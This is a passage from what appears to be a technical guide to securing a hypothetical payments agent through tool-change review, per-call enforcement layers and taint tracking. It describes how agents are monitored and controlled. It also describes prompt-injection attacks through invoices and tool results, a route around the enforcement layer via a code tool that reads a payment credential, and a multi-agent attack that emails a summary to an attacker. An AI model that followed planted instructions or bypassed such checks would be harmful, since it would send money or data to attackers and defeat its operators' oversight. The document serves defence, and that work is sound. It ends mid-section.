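Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026. It gives figures of 5% for rules that allow any shell command and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is hardly narrower than the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether both figures are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone with a rule had a broad one, or shares of the people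 with rules, in which case about half did. The company adds that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

A review that relied on a person seeing each command is no longer valid for these users, even if no tool has changed. The payments agent could lose its main safeguard in the same way. Suppose an approver who is asked to confirm a €14,000 payment to a familiar supplier ticks "don't ask again for this supplier". After that, a forged invoice in that supplier's name would skip approval, whatever the amount.

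The permissions in the hashed record should therefore include users' rules as well as the developers'. The team could also let users add only narrow rules that expire, such as one allowing payments of up to €15,000 to one supplier until Friday. If users keep requesting the same exception, the €10,000 limit may be too low, and the team should change it for everyone after a review.

### Which changes need a new review

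A team that stops the agent for every mismatch will soon start accepting changes without reading them. The team needs to sort changes by how they affect the sources, sinks and permissions found in the original review, and the checks between them. A change needs a new review if it adds a source, sink or permission, or gives the agent a way around a check. Other changes need a quick look if they could alter how the model uses a tool or what the tool returns. The rest can go live automatically.

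For the payments agent, this gives:

| Change | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A server adds a tool that the agent may not call | Live automatically | The model never receives it |
| A credential loses access that the agent doesn't use | Live automatically | The agent can do less than before |
| The supplier lookup gets a new description | Quick look | The model may use the tool differently |
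| A downloaded package gets a small bug fix | Quick look | A person can read every changed line |
| The payment scheduler gets a new input | New review | Existing limits may not cover it |
| A server moves to a new address or a new owner | New review | Someone else may now receive the data |
| A credential or allow-rule becomes broader | New review | A safeguard may no longer apply |
| The team switches to another model | New review | Every step that relies on the model's judgement may change |

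Removing a tool usually belongs with the automatic changes, but not if the tool performed a check. If the server that looks for duplicate invoices is removed and the workflow continues without it, the agent can pay the same invoice twice.

In a quick look, one person compares the old and new text and reruns a few recorded tasks. The tasks are necessary because the experiments with edited tools showed that a description can read better and still lead the model to worse results. A new review covers only the parts that the change affects. For example, the new input on the payment scheduler requires a new review of the payment limits, but not of the chat tool.

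Legitimate changes can still alter an agent a great deal. Postmark says its genuine MCP server grew from 4 tools to 24 in about a year. If a team approved the server for sending email, its agent should not automatically gain the 20 new tools, which is a good reason to keep a list of permitted ones.

A series of small edits can also change a description's meaning substantially, even if each edit looks harmless on its own. Reviewers should therefore compare each change with the last fully reviewed version, not just the last accepted one. If they are unsure whether a quick look is enough, they should do a full review.

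### Two official models

Regulators have faced the same question with AI products that change after approval. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes this as a change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or a change in the system's intended purpose.

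Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to these systems doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it by the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission must also issue guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification. In June it was still working on them, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

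The payments agent is probably outside these rules. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, which are quite different from paying a supplier's invoice. The definition is still a useful test for a team to apply.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts more weight on agreeing changes in advance. Under its final guidance for medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the manufacturer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised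 the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Mondaq, 2025), though some changes still require one.

The FDA's approach suits an agent with changing tools better. The European exception covers systems that continue to learn, and it is unclear whether that includes an agent whose model stays fixed while other companies change its tools. A change control plan also ties each expected change to a test. For example, the finance team's plan could allow a new description for the supplier lookup without a full review if its inputs stay the same, 30 recorded invoices lead to the same payments as before, and one person has read the new text.

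The finance team would have to adapt the model in one respect, because it often learns about a change to a remote tool only when the hashes no longer match, whereas a device manufacturer decides when to change its own software and can run the tests first. The team's plan therefore has to keep the tool blocked from the time the team finds the mismatch until the tests have passed.

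## Enforcing rules on each tool call

Approving a version of a tool doesn't check the individual calls that the agent makes with it. The payment scheduler's hash can still match the approved one when the agent sends money to a criminal's account. To stop that payment, the team needs an enforcement layer, software between the agent and its tools that decides whether each call may run. The decision can take less than a millisecond, but routing every call through the layer and supplying the rules and facts for a correct decision take far more work.

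### From call to verdict

Suppose the agent has read an invoice and calls the payment scheduler with a supplier, an account number, a date and an amount of €9,400. The layer then goes through five steps.

1. Intercept the call. The layer holds it, so nothing has reached the scheduler yet.
2. Gather the facts. The arguments come from the call, and the user's identity and role come from the login. Company records supply the account number on file. The layer's own record of the session shows what the agent has read and done so far.
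3. Evaluate the policy. One rule may allow payments of up to €10,000 while another denies payments to an unknown account, so the layer needs a fixed order of precedence. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor called FORGE in which one denial overrides any number of permissions. If no rule matches, a default applies.
4. Allow, deny or ask. An allowed call goes to the scheduler unchanged. A denied call never gets there, and the agent receives the reason so that it can try something else. If the policy requires a person, the call waits until that person has seen the exact arguments.
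5. Log the call, the facts, the deciding rule and the outcome. If a verdict turns out to be wrong, the log shows whether the cause was a bad rule or an out-of-date record.

The team also has to decide whether a tool call goes through when the check itself breaks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, let the call through if their checking code fails, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. That is reasonable for posting a note in the team's chat but dangerous for the payment scheduler, because an attacker could switch off the comparison of account numbers by overloading the supplier database.

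### Routes around the layer

The layer can stop only the calls that pass through it, so every call must pass through it. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and the guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give for FORGE depends on it. FORGE intercepts calls made through the agent framework or common web libraries. It doesn't intercept calls that the agent's code makes over a raw network connection or directly through another program's input and output streams.

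The payments agent could acquire such a route by accident. Suppose the team adds a tool that runs Python so the agent can add up long invoices, and the tool can read a file containing the scheduler's password. The agent can then write a few lines of code that call the scheduler directly, and the layer receives only a request to run Python, not a payment request.

The remedy is to keep the credential away from the agent. FORGE can add it to a web request after approving the request. If only FORGE holds the credential, a request that bypasses FORGE will lack it, and the scheduler will reject the request.

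Attacks can also work through the agent's final reply. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against planted instructions, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the text of the reply, which FORGE did not check in that set-up. Harm can also happen inside a tool after the layer has approved the call, as when the counterfeit Postmark package added its hidden recipient.

### Conditions on a single call

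The simplest rules look at one call at a time. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for them. Their own example is a bank transfer, which needs the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member. A rule for the payments agent would look much the same:

```
rule @check_account
trigger schedule_payment
check !account_matches_record
enforce user_inspection
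end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule. The check is a condition, and the team has to write the code that looks up the supplier's record and returns true or false. The last part is the action to take, which here is to ask a person. Other options are to stop the agent, run a different action, or have a model reconsider the step.

With rules written by people, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of the unsafe runs in tests with agents that run code. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules for household robots, 96% of the resulting alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models may write better rules.

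Rules like these do not transfer well to a different agent. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) applied AgentSpec's rules for code to another coding agent. The rules blocked 26% of its harmless tool calls, largely because one rule refuses any use of Python. Part of that figure comes from the test, which treated every question to the user as a refusal.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of permitted and forbidden calls and blocks any call that matches no rule. For the payments agent, a rule could permit the scheduler only for amounts up to €10,000 and only for the account on file.

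Writing such a list for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write it from the user's request and revise it as the agent learns more. A planted instruction could fool this model as well, so Progent passes each revision to a solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver compares the calls that the old and new lists permit. A revision takes effect immediately if it adds no permissions and otherwise needs approval.

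Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks with instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, while the agent still did its ordinary tasks about as well. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, but an attacker would concentrate on those, so the protection depends on the reliability of the person or program that approves them.

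### Conditions on records and history

To catch an invoice split into payments below the approval limit, a rule has to add up recent payments to the same supplier and require approval if the total exceeds €10,000. A rule that checks each payment separately would miss the split.

FORGE supports rules of this kind. It records the messages, tool calls and results of a session as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Its rules can then refer to anything earlier in the graph. In one deployment, a rule stopped a coding agent from publishing its changes until security scanners had checked every recent edit. In another, five agents shared a drug database that required prior approval. They broke this rule 40 times in 15 runs without FORGE and never with it, and gave the correct answer every time in both cases. (The same graph can carry labels for untrusted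 data, which the next section covers.)

Reddy and colleagues use simpler deterministic gates, which are short functions that read the proposed call and the current database, then allow the call or refuse it with a reason. They never write to the database or call a model. The gates are meant for tools that carry out any well-formed request, even one that company policy forbids. In an airline benchmark, 78% of the agent's failures left the wrong data in the database without any error message.

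A gate for the payments agent could look up the invoice number and refuse the payment if the company has already paid that invoice. Without this check, the scheduler might pay it twice.

A gate gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, but that answer can be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each refusal with a correct solution of the task. The cancellation gate refused 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate refused 42 calls, only two of them correctly. A team should therefore count correct and incorrect refusals for each rule separately, because an average over these two gates would look tolerable.

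### Rules compiled from written instructions

Many rules are already written in prose, for example in a finance handbook or a skill's documentation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns such prose into rules that a solver can check.

Suppose the handbook requires staff to match every invoice to a purchase order before paying it. VIGIL converts the agent's calls into a uniform list of events, each with an action, named arguments and a result. A language model then drafts a rule using only names from that list. Here the rule would require a successful match of invoice x before any payment of invoice x. The rule must refer to the same invoice both times, because otherwise matching one invoice would permit the payment of another. The solver checks whether the recorded events contradict the rule and, if they do, identifies the call responsible.

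Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a written rule:

| | Violations caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| A language model that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |

The comparison favours VIGIL because many of these violations can be seen only across several steps. On AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL caught 99% of violations and AgentSpec caught 97%. Progent's many false alarms came from its lists of permitted calls, because a written policy rarely mentions every safe command.

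VIGIL's own errors had different causes. It raised one false alarm because the model dropped a word when compiling a rule. The original rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the compiled rule restricted all changes, so VIGIL flagged the move of a single appointment. Somebody should read the compiled rules before they go live. In one violation that VIGIL missed, a script created an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive first. VIGIL missed it because it treated the whole script as one call.

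The method also finds gaps in the instructions themselves. Li and colleagues ran VIGIL on 216 runs with published skills and confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. One involved NVIDIA's skills, which set no limit on retries, so an agent kept submitting expensive computing jobs after each failure. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

### A model that judges system calls

A check that catches harm inside a tool has to run below the tool, in the operating system. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls while a coding agent's tools run. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

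Joos and Pradel illustrate the difference between AgentSpec and AgentBouncer with a tool that checks whether a code change is well formed but also silently deletes a system file that stores group passwords. The tool call looks harmless, so none of AgentSpec's rules stops it. AgentBouncer denies only the request to delete the file, so the rest of the tool runs and the agent finishes its work.

Most requests, such as reading a shared library, match a fixed list of 60 permitted patterns. Stored decisions from earlier in the same run cover most of the others. A language model judges whether each remaining request is necessary and whether it is safe, based on the user's task, the tool call and the request itself. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the model has to be that it is safe.

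Across 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the success rate from 99% to 11%. When not under attack, the agent solved 73% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71% with no supervision. Most of the attacks that still succeeded did something that looks harmless on its own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. AgentSentinel, an earlier system, also has a model judge what tools do, but only after they act, and then kills the program responsible. A third of the attacks succeeded against it, including 24 that had done all their damage before AgentSentinel killed the program.

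The finance team could use this method for the skill that compares supplier statements, because its scripts run on the company's own machine. The method would not help with the payment scheduler, which runs on another company's server, so the team can check only the outgoing request.

### The expensive part is calling a model

The systems differ enormously in cost, depending on how often they call a language model:

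| System | What makes the decision | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Rules | 0.19 ms in the monitor, 0.72 ms as seen by the agent (medians) |
| VIGIL | A solver, using rules that a model compiled | 4.38 s per run: 4.05 s for the model, 0.27 s for the solver, the rest for preparation |
| AgentBouncer | Lists and stored decisions, with a model for the rest | 79% more time and 38% more money per task |
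| AgentSentinel | A model | 356% more time and 364% more money per task |

AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task and used its model for only 7.8 of them, at 3.3 seconds each. AgentSentinel called a model about 64 times per task. Joos and Pradel calculate that AgentBouncer would use 25.5 hours of model time per task without its list and stored decisions.

Suppose the payments agent handles 300 invoices a day and makes six tool calls for each. Checking all 1,800 calls would take a little over a second at FORGE's speed, but more than an hour and a half at 3.3 seconds per call.

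VIGIL's overhead could also fall. Li and colleagues suggest storing the compiled rules for each skill, which would reduce the overhead to about a third of a second per run. The team would then have to recompile the rules whenever the skill or its instructions changed, and could detect those changes from the hashes it already keeps.

Runs can take longer even when each rule check is fast. FORGE changed mean run time by less than 7% on a customer-service benchmark, averaged over three models. In airline tasks, for example, the time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds. In the drug-database system it rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and in a short test with emails it rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of this to refusals, after which the agent has to call its model again and try another way. Including the next step in a refusal, such as "request approval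 first", may therefore save more time than a faster rule checker.

### When a refusal helps the agent finish

Enforcement can make an agent more useful, although people often assume it makes agents safer but less useful. In the airline benchmark, four gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

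If the agent cancels a booking that it should have kept, the task has failed, and the agent receives no error. If a gate blocks the cancellation and returns the reason, the agent can still find the right answer. In one task, however, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

Nearly all the gain came from the cancellation gate. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates for the same tasks they tested on, so the effect might be smaller on other tasks. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that experiment.

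FORGE provides some independent support. On airline tasks from the same benchmark, it raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% across three more capable models, although one of the three did slightly worse. On retail tasks the gain was about one percentage point, and a set of retail gates produced no gain. The retail tools already refuse most forbidden changes, so an extra check adds little. If the payment scheduler rejected duplicate invoices itself, the finance team wouldn't need a gate for them.

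The airline rules only blocked actions that were wrong anyway, but stricter rules can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. One FORGE policy refused actions unless the user had asked for their effect and their targets came from an acceptable source. On AgentDojo, it cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

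### A tool that appeared this morning

Suppose one of the 20 servers adds a tool called export_ledger, which sends the month's payments to an outside accountant. No rule mentions it because nobody on the team knew it existed.

The simplest answer is default denial. The layer blocks every tool that has no rule, as Progent does, and the agent works without that tool. How much this limits the agent depends on its work. Joos and Pradel tried AgentBouncer without its model, so that it denied everything outside its fixed list. No attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8% of its tasks, down from 73%, because the list did not allow it to change the files it was supposed to repair. A coding agent needs different files and commands for every task, whereas the payments agent did its job without export_ledger yesterday and can do so again today.

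Rules can also be based on what tools do instead of their names. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) describes each tool by facts such as "runs system commands", "uses the network" or "changes remote records". One of its rules rejects any tool that combines system commands with network access. The finance team could forbid every tool that sends data outside the company once the agent has read suppliers' bank details. This rule would cover export_ledger as soon as it was added, if the layer had correct facts about it.

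Those facts are hard to get. Ravindran and Deochake tested their rules on eight harmless tools and eight malicious copies with the same descriptions. The table shows the results as they added evidence:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 5 |
| Plus system calls and effects seen in trial runs | 6 | 0 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 |

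The rules never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence. In a separate test, they judged all 20 scenarios of live tool use correctly, but Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios and the rules together. Sixteen tools are also too few to estimate error rates well. The first row is the most useful for the finance team, because the team often has only a description on the morning a tool appears.

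*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) proposes checking a tool's code against the policy. An analyser lists every effect the code could have, such as writing a file or contacting a server, and the agent's software blocks the tool if the policy forbids any of them. This check alone would be too strict, because a tool that can write to any file might only ever write to the permitted folder.

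The tool's developer wraps each risky operation in a small sandbox, and each call includes its own limits for that sandbox. For example, a call to export_ledger could be limited to the accountant's web domain. The analyser also checks that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or changed the limits before they reach it.

Adam and colleagues tested this on three situations, each in a legitimate and a harmful version. The combined method was right in all six cases. Code analysis alone was right in five and wrongly blocked a legitimate action in the sixth. A fixed sandbox around the whole server was right in only three.

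This design is promising but has very little evidence behind it so far. The prototype reads only tools written in Rust, and many servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. Tool developers would have to add the sandboxes. A remote server would also have to prove that it runs the code that the analyser examined. The finance team can't expect that from 20 servers today.

For now, default denial suits the payments agent best. Rules about effects are still useful as a second barrier for tools the team has already approved, because an update may give a tool a new ability that rules about its name wouldn't cover.

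### Facts that the rule never receives

Even a perfectly enforced rule catches only violations that its author foresaw and that can be detected from its inputs. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) studied cases where the agent cannot see the fact that determines whether an action breaks a policy. One case involves no attack, only a user's normal request that an assistant share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with ordinary names, but one of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay that only managers and the personnel department may read.

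Wu and Gong wrote 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 harmless ones, and tested five models on them. The models broke the policy in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced the average from 95% to 41%. That is a large improvement, but the rule about confidential files doesn't identify which files are confidential.

A simple scanner that searched outgoing text for things such as salaries and prices caught about 40% of the violations. Wu and Gong then gave a checker called Sentinel (unrelated to AgentSentinel) the company's records on every contact and document. Sentinel computes what would change if the call went ahead and tests the result against seven rules. It caught 88% of the violations, classified 93% of all runs correctly, and took less than a millisecond per call.

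These results reflect ideal conditions, since the records were complete and the rules covered the benchmark's own categories. Sentinel still missed 37 violations. In 24, the rules did not cover some detail of a risky case. In the other 13, a model did something harmful in a case that Wu and Gong had designed to be safe. Complete records did not help with actions that the rule writers had not foreseen.

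The payments agent could easily make a mistake of this kind. Suppose the legal department freezes payments to a supplier over a dispute but records the freeze only in its own case files. The supplier's next invoice is genuine, the account number matches, and the amount is under the limit, so the payment passes every rule and the agent sends it.

Connecting the list of frozen suppliers takes an afternoon once somebody thinks of it. The finance team could ask its most experienced clerk which records they check before paying an unusual invoice, and connect those first. After each wrong payment, somebody can look in the log to see which facts the layer had and work out which one was missing.

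The layer also needs a rule for gaps it can detect in the records. In Sentinel's design, the system refers the decision to a person when the records are too incomplete. If the payments agent tries to pay a supplier whose record has no account number, the comparison can't find a mismatch, and a carelessly written rule would let the payment through.

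## Tracking where data came from, and what that costs

A rule on a tool call can check the call's arguments, but not where their values came from. An account number from the supplier database looks just like one from an attacker's email. Taint tracking distinguishes them by labeling data from chosen sources, following the labels as the data moves, and checking them before the data reaches a sink.

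Engineers developed taint tracking for ordinary programs, where it is accurate but often too slow for daily use. In an agent, moving labels takes very little time compared with running the language model, but the tracking is less accurate because nobody can say exactly which parts of its input the model used.

### Four lines of code

Suppose a payment program contains these lines:

```
1  account = supplier_record()
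2  typed = read_invoice()
3  if override: account = typed
4  schedule_payment(account)
```

The team has marked `read_invoice` as an untrusted source and `schedule_payment` as a sink. The tracker then works as follows:

1. On line 1 the account number comes from the company's own records, so it gets no label.
2. On line 2 the tracker attaches the label "invoice" to the number that the supplier typed.
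3. On line 3, if the override is on, the program copies the typed number into `account`, and the tracker copies the label with it. When an operation combines two values, the result gets the labels of both.
4. Before line 4 runs, the tracker looks for a label on `account`. It stops the payment if it finds one.

With the override off, the payment goes through. A static review has to warn about line 3 either way, because the override's setting isn't known at review time.

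The tracker follows only data that the program copies or computes with. Suppose line 3 instead chose between two accounts on file, depending on whether the typed number begins with "DE". The invoice would determine who gets the money, but none of its text would end up in `account`, so most trackers would attach no label. Engineers call this an implicit flow. It matters a lot for agents because a model that reads an email and then picks a tool is making this kind of choice.

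### Why labels slow a program down

A processor runs a program as a long series of small instructions, such as adding two numbers. For each one, the tracker has to read the labels of the inputs, combine them and store the label of the result. That takes several extra instructions, and many trackers must also run the program in an emulator to intercept every step.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) puts the slowdown from tracking data instruction by instruction at 2 to 20 times, not counting the delay added by the emulator. *SandTrap* (Razeen, Lebeck and colleagues, 2018) cites 10 to 30 times for compiled code, although one system reduced this to between 1.5 and 3 times by keeping labels in processor registers the program was not using. *Iodine* (Banerjee, Devecsery and colleagues) puts the slowdown at up to 100 times.

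TaintDroid, a tracker for Android phones, was much faster because of how Android ran apps when Enck and colleagues built it. An interpreter used tens of machine instructions to carry out each step of an app's bytecode, an intermediate form of the program. If handling the label adds four instructions, a 30-instruction step takes about 13% longer, while a one-instruction step in a compiled program takes five times as long.

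TaintDroid also saved work by tracking some data coarsely. It kept a label for each variable inside an app, but only one for each message between apps and one for each file. If an app sent a greeting and the user's location in one message, both arrived with the label "location".

The first version of TaintDroid, from 2010, added 14% to the running time of small test programs. The 2014 version added up to 32% on a processor-heavy test, but caused no noticeable delay in interactive apps. The increase probably reflects Android's new just-in-time compiler, which made apps faster, so the label work took up a larger share of the running time. In a 2010 study, researchers used TaintDroid to test 30 popular apps and found that 15 sent users' locations to advertising servers.

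### A monitor that its platform left behind

TaintDroid's low overhead depended on the Android interpreter that Enck and colleagues had modified. Starting with Android 4.4, a new runtime compiled most of an app's code into machine code at installation, so that code no longer passed through the interpreter.

App developers also began to include their own compiled libraries more often, and TaintDroid doesn't let apps load these. The restriction affected fewer than 5% of the popular free apps that Enck and colleagues checked in 2010. By 2016, Razeen and colleagues found such libraries in over 43% of 86,000 widely downloaded apps. The two samples differ, so the true growth may be somewhat smaller, but a tracker that excludes even a third of popular apps is of little use.

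Other researchers later built label tracking into the new runtime, again with an overhead of 14%, but the compiled libraries remained a problem. They had to rebuild the tool because Google had changed the runtime to make phones faster, not because anyone had attacked TaintDroid.

The finance team could lose a monitor in the same way. Suppose its tracker labels each tool result as it passes through the team's own software. If the model's provider starts running one of those tools on its own servers, as Anthropic does with web search, the result can reach the model before the tracker labels it.

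### Tracking only when labelled data appears

SandTrap reduces the slowdown for compiled code by running it without tracking until it touches labelled data. It blocks access to the memory that holds this data. When a thread (one of the tasks that an app runs in parallel) tries to read that memory, the processor raises an error, and SandTrap moves the thread into an emulator that tracks every instruction, while other threads keep running at full speed.

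Razeen and colleagues tested SandTrap on Instagram. They tracked data from the microphone while the app processed photographs, so the app's compiled code had no labelled data to handle. The code ran at close to normal speed, and the phone used 10% more energy. Continuous tracking during the same work made the code about eight times slower and used 44% more energy. SandTrap slows the code about as much when it does handle labelled data, so the overhead depends mainly on which sources the user chooses to track.

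### Removing checks that will not be needed

Iodine, the tracker by Banerjee and colleagues, uses static analysis to decide which tracking steps to leave out. An ordinary static analysis can remove some of them. In the four-line program, it can show that line 1 never handles invoice data, so that line needs no tracking. It has to keep the other tracking steps because line 3 might run.

Iodine first runs the program on typical inputs and records what was always true in those runs. Suppose the override was always off. Iodine then analyses the program as if line 3 never copied anything, finds that `account` never has a label, and removes the check on line 4. It also adds a quick test that detects the override before the copy happens.

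If somebody turns the override on, Iodine switches to a version of the program that has all the checks an ordinary static analysis would keep, and the program continues from the same point. This works only if every label is still correct at that moment, so Iodine removes a tracking step only when the step would have changed nothing so far.

The check on line 4 passes this test because `account` had no label to find. The labelling on line 2 fails it, even though the label never reaches the payment while the override is off. If Iodine removed the labelling and the override then came on, the typed number would enter `account` without a label. An earlier method did remove such steps and had to rerun the program from the beginning whenever an assumption failed, which a mail server can't do once it has sent mail.

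Banerjee and colleagues tested Iodine on the Postfix mail server and the Nginx web server. Tracking everything slowed the servers about sevenfold. Ordinary static analysis cut the overhead to 37%, and Iodine cut it to 9%. If the typical inputs poorly predict later behavior, Iodine runs slower but is no less accurate.

### How one email labels everything after it

An agent's model reads the whole conversation at once and produces an answer without a readable series of copies and additions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the answer depends on everything in the conversation. The paper's system, FIDES, gives each message two labels, one for whether its content is trusted and one for who may read it.

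The answer gets the strictest combination of these labels, so one untrusted message makes the whole answer untrusted. If finance and purchasing may read an invoice, and finance and the legal department may read a contract, only finance may read a summary of both.

Now suppose the payments agent reads the mailbox. The first invoice is untrusted, so the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does every tool call the model makes afterwards, even one unrelated to the invoice, such as posting yesterday's totals in chat. If the policy requires trusted calls for anything consequential, the agent can do almost nothing after its first email. This is over-tainting, in which labels spread so widely that harmless actions look dangerous. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of agents and information flow, similarly concludes that a plain tool-calling agent could never use an email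 tool that checks labels.

FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted results out of the conversation. It stores each result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. If a task depends on the content, a second model without tools reads it and stores its answer in another variable. The main model can read that answer too, and a policy can treat it as fairly safe if it is restricted to "yes" or "no", because that leaves no room for planted instructions.

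Costa and colleagues tested this on the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as the model. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
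| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

The ordinary agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. With the checks, neither it nor FIDES fell for any, according to scores that Costa and colleagues corrected by hand. The checks halved the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed. FIDES completed more, but still fewer than the ordinary agent without checks. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points, and current models would probably handle the variables even better. Costa and colleagues do not report running times, but the second model adds delay and uses more tokens.

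FIDES's perfect security result depends on how the data was labeled. A field was labeled untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The test therefore shows that FIDES enforces its rules correctly with those labels, but a finance team has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

Every payment needs an amount, and the payments agent gets it from an untrusted invoice, so a rule that accepts only trusted arguments would block every payment. Hiding data can't solve this problem, so the team has to write code that replaces labelled values or clears their labels. For the account number, the code can look up the supplier and pass on the stored number, which has the database's label. For the amount, it can compare the invoice with the purchase order and clear the label if they match.

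A single mistake in any such exception defeats the tracking. The invoice also still determines which supplier the code looks up, so an attacker could trigger a payment to the wrong supplier, though not to the attacker's own account. People can make the doubtful decisions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes recent work that reduces the number of decisions people must make by having the agent take labels into account when it plans.

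### Writing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has the agent decide what to do before it sees any untrusted data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. For the payments agent it might look like this:

```
invoice = read_mailbox()
details = extract(invoice, "supplier, amount")
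record = look_up(details.supplier)
schedule_payment(record.account, details.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The `extract` step goes to a quarantined model, which reads the invoice but has no tools. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each tool call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a tool call, because the program is already written. It could still make the quarantined model report a false amount, so CaMeL needs labels as well as the separation. A policy could require a person to review any amount from an untrusted source unless it matches the purchase order.

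*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the separation alone, with the data policies switched off. It extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that give each other work, and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. The agents completed fewer tasks under the paper's extended version of CaMeL, but the loss was smaller for more capable models and modest for the strongest.

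They also found a way past CaMeL when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates, and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents treat it as data and follow their programs correctly. The coordinating agent then includes the summary in its written request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent writes a program that sends the summary to Julie and emails it to the attacker.

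Each agent followed its own rules, but the label disappeared when the text passed between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data, and the attack success rate was then 0.0%. TaintDroid had applied the same principle to messages between apps.

CaMeL also gives static reviewers back a workflow to examine, which they lose when the model picks its own tools. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in CaMeLoT, which checks each program before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the program into a graph, marks which values come from untrusted sources, and searches every path for a violation, such as a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. If it finds one, it returns the offending path to the model, which can then repair the program.

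The early check avoids the tool and model calls that a program would have made before failing. It can also block safe programs, because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times. Rules that depend on actual values can be checked only when the program runs.

CaMeL makes agents less flexible. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that it needs its own interpreter and accepts only a subset of Python, in which the model can't define its own functions. The paper proposes having the model write in Scala instead, whose compiler can check in advance that code working on confidential data can't print it, save it or send it anywhere. Like any fixed workflow, a program written in either system before the agent reads its email has no steps for unforeseen cases.

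### Spreading fewer labels

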